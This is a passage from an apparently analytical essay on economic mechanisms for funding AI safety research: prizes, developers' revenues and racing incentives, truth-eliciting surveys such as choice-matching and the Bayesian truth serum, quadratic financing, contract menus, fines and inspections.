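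The auction also rewards safer models rather than research, so a sponsor that wanted others to use a winner's method would have to make publication a condition of the bonus.

### What a modest prize bought in 2024

The ARC Prize offers some evidence of how real entrants respond to such a condition, although it rewarded capability, not safety. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to build AI systems that could solve unfamiliar visual puzzles. The organizers offered $600,000 to the first team to solve 85% of a hidden set, $50,000 in smaller prizes for the leading scores and $75,000 for the best papers. Winners had to publish their code.

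The contest attracted a lot of work for the money, although nobody won the $600,000. In five months, 1,430 teams submitted entries, and the best score on the hidden set rose from 33% to 55.5%. At least seven companies with more than $1 million in funding were working on the puzzles, and the organisers were surprised that such companies would change their plans to do so. Several large corporate laboratories also started internal projects.

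The contest was less successful at getting the best entrant to share its work. A team called MindsAI achieved the 55.5% but chose not to publish its method, which made it ineligible for a prize. First place went to a team that scored 53.5%. Because no one had reached 85%, MindsAI gave up at most part of the $50,000 for leading scores, and it evidently preferred to keep its method private. Other teams developed and published versions of the same general technique, so the public still gained something close to what MindsAI had withheld.

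Chollet and colleagues, who organised the contest, concluded that the smaller prizes "would not be sufficient" to make venture-funded startups and large corporate laboratories share their methods, and planned to redesign the next contest. The contest was not a clean test of this judgement, because entries had to run without internet access on a single graphics chip in under 12 hours, which excluded the large commercial models. The judgement is still consistent with the distinction between the cost of research and the cost of disclosure. Curiosity and prestige may have made up for much of the cost of research, but $50,000 did not cover the cost of disclosure for the leading team.

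### A $100 million prize beside a developer's revenue

A prize of $100 million would be generous by the standards of AI safety, since it is more than the minimum yearly budget that IFP recommends for the whole Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But it has become a small sum for the largest developers. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile* gives its yearly revenue, and Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* gives its revenue for the latest quarter, taken from a later filing.

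| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Time needed to take in $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 2 years and 5 months |
| 2024 | $386 million | 3 months |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | 8 days |
| July to September 2026 | $17 billion | 13 hours |

The last row is less certain because American rules require an audit of the yearly accounts in such a filing but not of the quarterly ones. Despite its revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $8.1 billion in 2025 and $693 million in the first half of 2026. But it is not short of money. In *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, Muppidi and Hirsch report that it earned more than $1 billion in interest in that half-year, or $100 million every 18 days.

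A rich company may still want a profitable prize, depending on what else it could do with the same staff and chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it had. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, and it kept about 66% of its $16.29 billion revenue after paying for this, partners' fees and marketing. At these average rates, moving $10 million of computing power from customers to a safety project would lose Anthropic about $45 million of profit. A project that appears to cost $10 million would then cost $55 million in total, about the most that a developer in the three-developer example could spend and still want to compete for $100 million.

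This probably overstates the cost, because a developer would give up its least profitable customers first or take the chips from other research. Still, it suggests that sponsors will underestimate the necessary reward if they count only salaries and the price of computing power. They might also find it easier to attract developers to projects that need skilled people but few chips.

Recognition could be worth more than the prize money. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* puts Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading at about $1.3 trillion. If winning a respected safety prize raised that value by 0.01%, shareholders would gain $130 million. For the same reason, a developer may refuse to enter if entering means revealing something that could alarm investors.

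Some developers also care about more than profit. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, with a legal duty to balance investors' profits against the benefit of humanity. It might therefore do some safety research at a loss. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the company plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. On his reading, it also will not slow down developing more capable models unless the rest of the industry does the same.

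### The larger prize for winning the race

Developers already compete for a much larger prize than any a sponsor could offer, which is to lead the market for the most capable AI. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this race with three developers. It starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its computing power to put into making its models more capable. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all three have at stake. If there is none, one of them wins the commercial prize, and a developer that arrives in month T wins with probability

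e^(−κT) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all three developers)

The number κ sets how much arriving early raises a developer's chance of winning. Gan uses 0.075 per month, so a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three were level.

Going more slowly gives safety research time to catch up. Let V be the reduction in accumulated danger from one more month of delay. If the developers could bind themselves to a common pace, they would accept the month whenever V was at least r, the rate at which they discount later income, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. A developer that decides alone accepts it only if

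V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers and π is the commercial prize's share of everything the industry has at stake. The discount rate is multiplied by N because each developer counts only a third of the danger it creates. The last term represents the customers that it could win from the other two by arriving sooner. With π at one half, the hurdle is 8.3% a month, 33 times as high as under a common rule. The racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance is 6%.

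Gan describes these inputs as illustrative. The three companies, the 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The prize's share is an assumption, and Gan chose κ so that the racing developers would put half their computing power into research. The model therefore cannot show that real developers hurry because of competition for the prize. Even within the model, the prize's contribution depends on how it is measured. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if each developer still ignores the danger it creates for the others, but only 39% if developers already take that danger fully into account.

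In the model, a month's delay at the racing pace lowers a developer's expected payoff by about 2.5% because it reduces the odds of winning. For Anthropic, that would be more than $30 billion, using its market value as a crude stand-in for the payoff. On that estimate, a $100 million prize would make up for about two hours of delay. Prizes are therefore unlikely to attract the people and chips that a developer thinks it needs to stay ahead. A sponsor has a better chance of funding work that doesn't affect the developer's position in the race.

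Successful safety research can also make the race faster. In one of Gan's calculations, safety research becomes 25% more productive, as it might if a prize led to a better method. If developers kept the same pace, this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63%. But they respond to the lower danger by raising the share of computing power they use for capability from 50% to 61%, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66%, though the research is still worth having.

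Paying one developer to slow down would thus be very expensive, and its rivals might not slow down too. A limit on all three would be far cheaper, because none would lose its place. In Gan's model, all three developers would be better off under such a limit and would need no payment to accept it, although each would then gain by secretly breaking it.

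## Getting developers to state their costs and risks truthfully

A sponsor could set a prize more sensibly if developers told it the smallest sum they would compete for. The simplest method is to ask them, which may work better than economists used to assume. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined data from 90 experimental studies and found that people lie surprisingly little, even when lying would earn them more. But those experiments tested individuals. A developer would probably regard naming a high figure as ordinary bargaining, and its managers work for shareholders who would prefer the larger sum.

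A more cautious sponsor could use an elicitation mechanism, a procedure that rewards people for truthfully reporting what only they know. Researchers have proposed one, choice-matching, to find out what rewards developers need, and another, the Bayesian truth serum, to estimate the risk of an AI disaster. Quadratic financing shows which research projects developers value, because they have to contribute their own money. A developer offered a menu of contracts shows how confident it is by the terms it picks.

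### How choice-matching pays for honesty

*Honesty via Choice-Matching*, a 2019 paper by Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, describes a way to get honest answers to a multiple-choice question when nobody can check them. Suppose a sponsor asks each developer whether it would need more than $50 million to compete for a milestone. Each developer also predicts what share of the others will say yes. The sponsor then pays each developer according to the score

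λS + (1 − λ)S̄

where S measures how accurate the developer's own prediction was, and S̄ is the average accuracy of the predictions by others who gave the same answer. The sponsor chooses the weight λ, between 0 and 1. If nobody else picked one of the possible answers, the developer scores zero whatever it said.

The sponsor has to measure accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people their best expected score when they state what they really believe. One such rule adds up the squared errors in a prediction and makes the total negative.

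The mechanism works because people treat their own situation as evidence about everyone else's. For example, developers that need more than $50 million might expect 60% of the others to say yes, while developers that need less expect 30%. If a developer that needs more says no, part of its payment will depend on predictions of 30%, which it believes are wrong. With squared errors and λ at one half, it loses an average of 0.09 points by lying, or $90,000 at $1 million a point.

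Cvitanić and colleagues prove that honesty is each respondent's best policy, provided that the others are honest and four conditions hold:

- Respondents start from the same beliefs about how the answers are likely to divide, although the sponsor need not know what those beliefs are.
- Each respondent thinks it possible that every answer will have at least one taker among the others.
- Respondents whose honest answers differ also make different predictions.
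- Respondents whose honest answers agree make the same prediction.

The last condition will never hold exactly, but it is enough if respondents who agree make more similar predictions than those who don't.

The number of developers is a tighter limit, because the mechanism needs at least two more respondents than there are possible answers. With four developers, the sponsor can only ask a yes-or-no question. The sponsor would need seven developers to sort them into five price bands, and it cannot ask for an exact figure. ZEW's survey of developers could therefore have too few respondents, especially if the EU admitted only firms based there.

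### ZEW's sale of graphics processors

Rehse and Valet would use a form of choice-matching that involves no predictions. The EU would pick some of the preregistered developers at random and ask each to state the smallest reward that would make it try to reach the milestone first. Each would also state the most it would pay for some graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. The EU would then offer each developer the processors at the price named by another developer that stated a similar minimum reward, and would ideally require it to buy them.

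The plan relies on a link between the two answers. Developers whose research needs a lot of computing power will probably want larger rewards and also value processors more. A developer that overstates its minimum reward will therefore match with one that values the processors more than it does, and the price will be too high. The EU can then use the answers to see how many developers each possible prize would attract and choose a prize that fits its budget.

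Rehse and Valet write that the opposite holds for a developer that understates its minimum reward, but the opposite of paying too high a price is getting a bargain. Suppose a developer values a batch of processors at $10 million. If it understates its minimum, it matches with a developer that values the batch at $8 million. If it overstates its minimum, it matches with one that values the batch at $12 million. An obligation to buy therefore punishes overstating but rewards understating. If the developer may refuse the offer, it loses nothing by overstating.

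The general form of choice-matching avoids this problem because the matched respondent's decision replaces the developer's own. The sponsor could draw a random price, say between $0 and $20 million, and sell the developer the batch if the price is below the matched respondent's valuation. A developer that overstated its minimum might have to buy at a loss, and one that understated it might miss a purchase it wanted.

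| Terms of sale | Understates its minimum | Tells the truth | Overstates its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must buy at the matched developer's valuation | Gains $2 million | Breaks even | Loses $2 million |
| May refuse to buy at that price | Gains $2 million | Breaks even | Breaks even |
| Buys if a random price is below that valuation | Gains $2.4 million on average | Gains $2.5 million on average | Gains $2.4 million on average |

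Only the random price makes honesty the best policy, and by just $100,000.

ZEW's version also gives developers no reason to be honest about what the processors are worth to them. A developer's stated valuation affects only the price that someone else pays, so a developer could overstate it to raise a rival's price. Cvitanić and colleagues address this with a weight, λ, that makes each respondent's own choice count part of the time.

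### When the answers also set the prize

The proof that choice-matching works assumes that respondents care only about the payment for their answers. In ZEW's survey they would also care about the prize, because their answers help to set it. Suppose a developer has a one-in-three chance of winning, and overstating its minimum would raise the prize by $5 million. The lie is then worth about $1.7 million on average, so to deter it, lying has to cost the developer more than that in the processor sale.

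In the example above, an obligation to buy would be barely enough to deter exaggeration, since it costs the exaggerating developer $2 million, and the random price would not be enough. The sponsor would have to sell batches worth about $170 million to make the random price's penalty match the gain from exaggerating, assuming the gap between the two valuations stayed at a fifth and the range of prices grew in proportion. A sponsor that paid for predictions instead would have to offer more than $18 million a point, rather than $1 million, and might easily spend more on getting honest answers than on the prize.

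A cheaper remedy is to base each developer's prize only on the other developers' answers, so that none can raise its own prize by exaggerating. Suppose three developers need $20 million, $30 million and $40 million, and the sponsor offers each the average of the other two figures. The first can compete for $35 million, the second for $30 million and the third for $25 million.

This creates a weaker temptation to understate costs. If the first developer claims to need only $10 million, the second's prize falls to $25 million, so the second drops out and the first faces no competition. The rule also excludes the third developer, which has the highest costs, even when everyone is honest. The sponsor would also have to explain publicly why it was offering three companies different sums for the same result.

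This rule also would not stop developers from colluding. If all three agreed to add $20 million to their figures, they would raise one another's prizes by the same amount. With a one-in-three chance of winning, each would gain about $6.7 million on average. The processor sale would not reveal the collusion, because developers with similar costs would still give similar answers and match with one another as before.

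Cvitanić and colleagues prove that if all respondents swap the labels on their answers, so that everyone who means "high" says "low" and the reverse, nobody gains by deviating alone. They consider this harmless because the swap doesn't raise anyone's score. But when the answers set the size of a prize, developers can profit by agreeing to report high costs. They also argue that respondents who cannot communicate will probably settle on honesty, which is a risky assumption about a handful of companies in one industry.

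Rehse and Valet acknowledge the danger of collusion and think careful design could reduce it. For example, a sponsor could announce a maximum prize before the survey, or keep the right to cancel the contest if the answers looked inflated. It could also survey researchers ineligible for the prize, although they would know less about a developer's costs. Rehse and Valet want only a rough estimate and would rather pay too much than too little, so modest exaggeration would not ruin their plan.

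### Trials with cottage pies and solar panels

A mechanism that rewards honesty in theory can still fail if people misunderstand it. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* reviews economists' many experiments on this problem. In *A Choice Matching Approach for Discrete Choice Analysis*, Cerroni, Derbyshire and colleagues (2023) tested choice-matching in a laboratory with 130 consumers from around Belfast. Each person made 12 hypothetical choices between cottage pies that differed in price, fat, salt and whether the farmer had used antibiotics. People tend to overstate what they would pay in such surveys.

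Sixty-six of the participants also predicted what the others would choose, and could earn up to £10 for accuracy. There was a 70% chance that the average prediction of people who had made the same choice would replace their own. If this had made them more honest, they should have put lower values on the pies' features than the other 64 did, but the average values did not differ. Individual values varied less in the choice-matching group on four of seven measures, but this may only mean that the two groups had different tastes.

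Cerroni and colleagues also tested whether people who made the same choice made the same predictions, as the theory requires. The data did not contradict this in about 54% of 216 tests. This is weak support because each session had only 10 to 14 people, and groups that small rarely provide enough data to contradict the theory.

A field experiment in Warsaw came closer to ZEW's plan, since participants stated sums of money and made a choice about a second good instead of predictions. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2026), in *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences*, asked 195 residents how much extra tax they would pay each year for solar panels in public spaces. The residents also divided 1,000 zloty (about €220) between themselves and a foundation that plants forests. The researchers promised the choice-matching group that they would draw three people at random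 and divide the money for each using the average split chosen by people with similar answers about the panels. Someone who exaggerated their support for solar power might therefore have to give more to the foundation than they wanted.

The choice-matching group offered 300 zloty a year on average, compared with 198 in the other group. Zawojska and Krawczyk give reasons to believe the higher figure, but nobody knows what the residents would really have paid. The two answers were also only weakly correlated, at 0.145, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers described the survey to 166 other people, only about half expected those who gave more to the forest to offer more for the panels. Respondents who don't expect such a link have no reason to think they will gain by being honest.

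ZEW's plan could fail in the same way. A developer whose project needs many skilled people but few chips would want a large reward and have little use for more chips. The EU would need to check that most developers' costs rise with their demand for chips, and that developers know this about one another. In Warsaw, only 58% of the choice-matching group said they had definitely understood the instructions, compared with 81% of the other group, but firms would have the resources to study the rules.

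Zawojska and Krawczyk list five earlier uses of choice-matching, including surveys of scientists, investors and patients. None involved AI developers, and the rewards were far smaller than a developer might gain by inflating a prize.

### The Bayesian truth serum and the price of risk

Choice-matching is a refinement of an older mechanism. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gives high scores to answers that are more common than the respondents collectively predicted. As in choice-matching, each respondent answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. A respondent who chooses answer k scores

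log(xₖ / yₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ log(pⱼ / xⱼ)

where xⱼ is the share of people who chose answer j, pⱼ is the respondent's own prediction of that share, and yⱼ is the geometric mean of everybody's predictions (the average you get by multiplying n numbers together and taking the nth root). The first term rewards surprisingly common answers, and the second deducts points for inaccurate predictions.

Suppose 100 experts say whether a training run of a certain size has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and each predicts what share of the experts will give each answer. Thirty say yes and 70 say no, while their average predictions are 20% for yes and 78% for no. Before the deduction for inaccurate predictions, those who said yes score log(30/20), or 0.41, and those who said no score log(70/78), or −0.11. An expert who believes the danger is real takes that belief as evidence that others share it,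 and thinks those who disagree will underestimate how many do. The expert therefore expects yes to be more common than predicted, and so expects a higher score from saying yes, even if it is the minority view.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes using the truth serum to set fees for AI developers. Some AI disasters would be too large for any private insurer to cover, and a bankrupt developer could not compensate the victims. Trout therefore proposes that the government take over developers' liability for such disasters and charge them a fee for each training run above a threshold of computing power. Joining would be compulsory, so the scheme does not have to meet the participation condition.

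A government agency would estimate how much harm each type of disaster would do. In a regular survey, experts (including the developers) would estimate how likely each type is. For example, if they put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at one in a thousand, the fee for that risk might be $100 million. A developer would then save $50 million by halving the risk. This would give it a strong reason to do safety research, but an equally strong reason to lie in the survey.

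Trout suggests raising the payments for high scores until developers gain more from honesty than from a lower fee. Alternatively, the agency could ignore a developer's own answers when it calculates that developer's fee, which Trout thinks might remove the conflict of interest entirely. This would remove the reason to understate the risk, but developers' answers would still affect their competitors' fees, so they could gain by overstating it. The payments for high scores would still have to outweigh that gain.

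Trout would have independent experts make up the vast majority of respondents so that everyone expects honest answers. But those experts lack the private information that the survey of developers was meant to collect. If five developers and 95 outsiders answered, an ordinary average would hardly reflect what the developers knew. Cvitanić and colleagues note that truth-serum scores also rank respondents by how well informed they are, so in theory the agency could give more weight to high scorers. However, this would also increase what a developer could gain by lying.

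Trout would fine colluding developers heavily and pay modest rewards to whistleblowers. He would also stop respondents from polling experts just before the official survey, since the truth serum works only if people base their predictions on their own information. One advantage is that a developer could report how dangerous it thinks a training run is without revealing the secrets behind that judgement. But the score measures agreement rather than accuracy, so if developers and experts all overlooked the same danger, the survey would set the fee too low and nobody would lose points for it.

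The truth serum is also hard to use in practice. Its guarantee of honesty holds only for very large groups, and Cerroni and colleagues point out that the organisers cannot work out in advance how large the group must be. The formula is so hard to follow that researchers have often just told participants that honesty would pay. According to Cvitanić and colleagues, such instructions change people's answers, but it is unclear how many people believe them. A developer with tens of millions of dollars at stake would work through the formula rather than rely on that assurance.

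Trout says the available studies agree with the theory, but he calls for more tests. A later online experiment with 877 people was discouraging. They rated ten statements on sensitive subjects such as sexism and ageing, and some could earn a bonus if their truth-serum scores were in the top half. The researchers expected those offered the bonus to admit to more views that others might disapprove of, but they admitted to fewer. The bonus may have made people more guarded, or the researchers may have misjudged which views were embarrassing. Either way, the experiment tested volunteers' opinions, not a company's estimate of its own risks.

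### Matching what developers pay for research

Trout would return money from the fees to developers as funding for safety research. Developers and their research partners would propose projects, and each developer would contribute to the ones it liked. The government would then top up each project by a rule called quadratic financing, which he takes from a 2019 paper by Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl. If developers contribute c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives a total of

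(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Suppose three developers contribute $4 million, $1 million and $1 million to a project. The square roots are 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 4. The square of 4 is 16, so the project receives $16 million, of which the government pays $10 million. If one developer had contributed all $6 million, the government would have added nothing. The rule therefore directs public money to research that several developers find useful, which each would otherwise leave to the others.

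The formula is designed to fund the right amount of research. At these contributions, one more dollar from the largest donor would add $2 to the project, while one more from either of the others would add $4. The largest donor therefore stops contributing when another dollar of research is worth 50 cents to it, and the others stop when it is worth 25 cents to each. Together, the three value the last dollar of research at one dollar.

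This calculation includes only what the research is worth to developers. Trout's fees are meant to make developers consider the harm to everyone else, since better safety research would lower the fees they pay. Without accurate fees, the rule would still put too little money into preventing disasters that mostly hurt the public.

The rule is also easy to exploit. If one developer poses as three donors who give $2 million each, its $6 million becomes $18 million, of which the government pays $12 million. Splitting the same money among ten fake donors would raise the total to $60 million. Two real developers could also gain by funding each other's projects. If each gives $3 million to its own project, each project receives $3 million, but if both split their money equally between the two projects, each project receives $6 million.

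Trout says the scheme would need basic defences against both dangers. The government could prevent the first by accepting contributions only from developers that it already regulates, because it would know who they were. Traded favours would be much harder to detect, since two developers might honestly value each other's research.

The derivation also assumes that donors benefit only from a project's results. But under Trout's plan, a developer could run a project it had helped to fund and receive the government's money as well. It would then have good reason to propose work it needed for its products anyway. Trout seems optimistic in expecting projects to need little vetting because the fees would steer developers towards the right problems.

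### Letting developers choose their contract

A sponsor can also learn something from a developer without asking it any questions. Suppose it offers two contracts for the same safety project. One pays $100 million if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. The other pays $20 million now and another $40 million on success. A developer that puts its chance of success at p expects 100p from the first contract and 20 + 40p from the second, in millions of dollars. It will choose the first if

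100p > 20 + 40p

which is true when p is above one third. The choice therefore tells the sponsor whether the developer thinks its odds are better or worse than that. Insurers sort customers in a similar way when they offer a cheaper policy that leaves more of each loss to the customer.

Unlike a survey, the menu makes a developer lose money on average whenever it misrepresents its chance of success. A developer with a 20% chance of success would lose $8 million on average by taking the first contract to look confident. A sincerely overconfident developer would also take that contract, but the sponsor would pay nothing if the project failed.

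A serious weakness of the menu is that the developer keeps the $20 million even if it does no work. Suppose the project costs $10 million. The table gives the developer's average profit from each option.

| Developer's chance of success | First contract | Second contract, doing the work | Second contract, doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $50 million | $34 million | $20 million |
| 30% | $20 million | $22 million | $20 million |
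| 20% | $10 million | $18 million | $20 million |

A developer with a 20% chance of success does best by taking the $20 million and not doing the research. The second contract leads to research only if the developer thinks its chance is between one quarter and one third. The sponsor could pay the $20 million in instalments as the developer showed evidence of work, but a developer can document its spending more easily than its effort.

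A larger bonus in the second contract would also help, but it would make the menu less informative. If the bonus rose from $40 million to $50 million, the work would be just worth doing for a developer with a 20% chance of success. But developers with chances between 33% and 40% would then switch to the second contract from the one that pays only for success.

Offering the second contract also makes confident developers more expensive. A sponsor that knew a developer had a 60% chance of success could hire it by promising about $17 million on success, which would just cover the developer's costs on average. When both contracts are on offer, that developer can make $34 million by taking the second. The sponsor could therefore cut the first contract's payment from $100 million only to about $73 million before the developer switched. The developer's remaining profit is an information rent, which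 the sponsor pays to attract less confident developers too.

A developer's choice may also depend on its finances rather than its chance of success. A small firm with an even chance of success would earn $10 million more on average from the first contract, but might still take the second because it could not survive a failure without the $20 million. The sponsor would then wrongly conclude that the firm had little faith in its method. The sponsor would learn more by offering the same contracts to a company as rich as Anthropic, which can afford the risk.

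## Whether promises and penalties can be enforced

In the menu of contracts above, a developer with poor odds does best by taking $20 million in advance and doing no research. A sponsor has a similar temptation once the research is finished, because it may be able to use the result without paying. A scheme's enforceability is how reliably the sponsor can be held to the payment it promised and the developer to what it agreed to do.

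### When the sponsor can change its mind

Suppose a developer spends $40 million to reach a milestone with a $100 million prize. The sponsor could then dispute the test results, say its budget has shrunk, or add a new condition, and offer only $10 million. If nobody else will pay for the result, the developer is better off accepting than getting nothing, even though it loses $30 million overall. A developer that expects this will not start the work. Vaccine makers similarly feared that buyers could push down the price after a factory was built.

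A sponsor that promises a prize in good faith may still fail to pay it. A new government may have other priorities, and American agencies generally cannot commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated. A prize that takes five years to win may therefore depend on several budgets and at least one election.

Doubt about payment has the same effect on entry as a smaller prize. If the three developers in the earlier entry model think there is only a 50% chance that the sponsor will pay, a $100 million prize is worth $50 million to them. The chance that a given developer enters falls from 55% to 35%, and the chance that at least one enters falls from 91% to 72%. A sponsor that does intend to pay would then spend an average of $72 million, twice what it would spend on a fully trusted $50 million prize that attracts the same entrants. To bring entry back to 55%, it would have to offer $200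 million.

| Remedy | What it protects the developer from | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow, in which a third party holds the prize money | Budget cuts and changes of government | The sponsor may deny that the result qualifies |
| Binding contract | Refusal to pay for a result that clearly meets the terms | Lawsuits are slow, and vague terms are hard to enforce |
| Independent judge | A sponsor that disputes a good result or tightens the test | The sponsor may no longer have the money |
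| Staged payment | Losing the cost of the whole project at once | The sponsor may still cheat at the last stage |

Escrow and an independent judge work best together, since the judge can then order the escrow holder to pay without asking the sponsor. The sponsor cannot use the money for anything else in the meantime, so the offer needs an expiry date. A contract alone may protect a developer less than it appears to. American government contracts usually let the agency cancel at its own convenience. The contractor then recovers its costs and some profit on finished work, but not the profit it expected on the rest.

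The developer needs less trust in the sponsor if it is paid in stages. If the sponsor divides the $40 million project into four equal parts and pays $25 million for each, the developer never has more than $10 million at risk. A sponsor that cheats at the first stage also loses the other three stages. But this requires milestones worth paying for separately, which many safety projects lack.

These remedies conflict with one of the defences against collusion, which was to let the sponsor cancel the contest if developers' stated costs looked inflated. Developers will value a prize less if the sponsor can withdraw it at will. The sponsor should use the right to cancel only before developers start spending, and should give it up once the contest opens.

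### When faking pays better than research

Now suppose the sponsor is sure to pay, but a developer could fake the result, for example by training a model to pass the sponsor's test without fixing the underlying failure. Let R be the reward, c the cost of doing the work, p the chance of catching a fake, and F the fine. Honest work earns the developer R − c. Faking costs it nothing at first and earns (1 − p)R − pF on average. Honest work therefore pays at least as well if

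c ≤ p(R + F)

The reward is added to the fine because a developer caught faking loses the reward and pays the fine. With a reward of $100 million, a cost of $40 million and a 25% chance of catching a fake, the reward and fine together must be at least $160 million, so the fine must be at least $60 million. If the fine is only $1 million, the chance of catching a fake has to be about 40%, almost the same as with no fine.

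The sponsor could instead raise the reward to $160 million and charge no fine. But it would then pay an extra $60 million every time an honest developer succeeded, whereas a fine costs it nothing if nobody cheats. A fine only works, however, if the developer can pay it. Anthropic can afford $60 million, but that could be more than everything a start-up owns, and raising a fine beyond what a start-up owns does not deter it any further.

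The condition also assumes that honest work always succeeds. If it succeeds only 80% of the time, and a developer that fails gets nothing, honest work earns $40 million on average instead of $60 million. The fine then has to be $140 million to make faking no more profitable than honest work. So when payment depends on results, the temptation to cheat is strongest in the research most likely to fail.

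In the United States, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim to the federal government can already owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. If the fake was worthless, the developer would have to repay its $100 million plus another $200 million, and a 13% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. But the government would have to prove that the developer knew the claim was false, which is much harder than showing that a safety method doesn't work.

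### Fines that drive away honest developers

Harsher terms have a cost when inspectors make mistakes. Let e be the chance that they wrongly accuse an honest developer, which then loses the reward and pays the fine. The condition for honest work becomes

c ≤ (p − e)(R + F)

The honest developer's average profit also falls to R − c − e(R + F). The table keeps the reward at $100 million, the cost at $40 million and the chance of catching a fake at 25%.

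| Chance of accusing an honest developer | Fine needed to deter faking | Honest developer's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $60 million | $60 million |
| 5% | $100 million | $50 million |
| 10% | $167 million | $33 million |
| 15% | $300 million | $0 |
| 20% | $700 million | A loss of $100 million |

With this reward, any fine large enough to deter fakers also keeps honest developers out once the error rate passes 15%. At a 20% error rate, the sponsor would have to double the reward to $200 million for an honest developer to break even.

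Better inspections help more than bigger fines. If inspectors caught half of all fakes and still accused 15% of honest developers, a fine of about $14 million would be enough, and honest developers would make about $43 million on average. The sponsor could also let developers appeal, or charge the full fine only when it has evidence of deliberate deception.

### Sharing out a limited number of inspections

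In *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, Fallah and Jordan (2023) work out how a sponsor should combine payments with inspections when it cannot inspect everyone. In their model, a developer decides how hard to work and whether to take a costly safety step. The sponsor observes neither decision and pays the developer a share of the value it produces. A developer that skips the safety step may cause harm, and if it does, it gets nothing. The sponsor can also inspect at random before it knows how the work turned out. An inspection reveals whether the developer took the safety step, but not how hard it worked.

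The logic is easiest to see if the developer's effort on everything else is fixed. Let k be the cost of the safety step, T the payment, a the chance that skipping the step causes harm, and b the chance of an inspection. The developer takes the step if

k ≤ T × [1 − (1 − b)(1 − a)]

The expression in square brackets is the chance that either the harm or an inspector exposes the developer. This is the honest-work condition without a fine, because Fallah and Jordan assume that a developer caught skipping the step loses only its payment. If the step costs $40 million, the payment is $100 million and the chance of harm is 1%, the sponsor has to inspect 39% of the time. Raising the payment to $200 million lowers that to 19%.

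Their main result is that payments and inspections can, up to a point, replace each other in this way. If inspections become more expensive, the sponsor should inspect less and pay more. If the safety step becomes more expensive, the sponsor should pay at least as much as before, but the best rate of inspection may go up or down, because a higher payment already gives the developer more to lose.

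Payment alone won't get a developer to take a safety step when harm is rare. Fallah and Jordan prove that no share of the value is enough if the chance of harm is below the cost of the step divided by the most value the developer can produce. If the step costs $40 million and the developer can produce at most $1 billion of value, payment alone fails for any harm less likely than 4%, even if the sponsor hands over the entire billion. Many of the disasters that sponsors worry about are probably less likely than that.

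Inspectors can save a sponsor far more than they cost. Suppose a sponsor deals with five developers under the same terms, with a 1% chance of harm, and each inspector can examine one developer. With two inspectors, the sponsor can inspect each developer 40% of the time and has to pay each about $99 million. With one inspector, the payment to each rises to about $192 million. The second inspector saves the sponsor more than $450 million across the five developers.

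When developers differ, Fallah and Jordan use an algorithm that divides inspections among them to give the sponsor the most value overall. In their example, developers differ only in how much they cost to inspect, and the sponsor may never inspect a large share of the expensive ones. A developer can therefore gain by making itself hard to inspect, for instance by keeping poor records. A sponsor could prevent this by making good records and access to staff a condition of payment.

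The results are mathematical and come from a model that omits false accusations. In the model, any harm is infinitely bad for the sponsor, so the sponsor insists on safety at any price. A real sponsor with a fixed budget might prefer to drop a developer that was too expensive to inspect.

### When rewards work better than sanctions

In the honest-work condition, a dollar of reward deters cheating as much as a dollar of fine. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between them also depends on how dangerous the technology is. In its model, pairs of developers race to reach a breakthrough. A safe developer has an extra cost each round and moves at speed 1. A reckless one avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed, s, but risks a disaster that would destroy everything it has gained.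 Developers tend to copy whichever strategy has been more profitable.

The outcome depends on the chance of disaster and on s, the speed of a reckless developer relative to a safe one. If the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/(3s), safe development spreads without help. If it is below 1 − 1/s, developers as a group do better by being reckless. Between those thresholds, they would all be better off if everyone were safe, but recklessness spreads anyway. When a reckless developer moves one and a half times as fast, this middle range runs from 33% to 78%.

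Han and colleagues then let safe developers respond to what their rivals did in the previous round. A safe developer can slow down a reckless rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities, or speed up a safe one by sharing knowledge or staff. Either response may slow down the developer that makes it.

In the middle range, sanctions usually reduce recklessness at least as much as rewards do, and they can help even if they slow the punisher as much as the target. Rewards do better only when they slow the giver considerably and speed up the recipient by much more. If a reward lowers the giver's speed by 1.5 units and raises the recipient's by 3, then by the paper's formula, developers that give such rewards can compete with reckless ones once the chance of disaster exceeds 44%, instead of 78%. Rewarders help safe development spread but remain rare, because safe developers that accept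 rewards without giving any do even better.

Below 33%, strong sanctions suppress risk-taking that would have benefited the group, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when people know early on that the risk is high.

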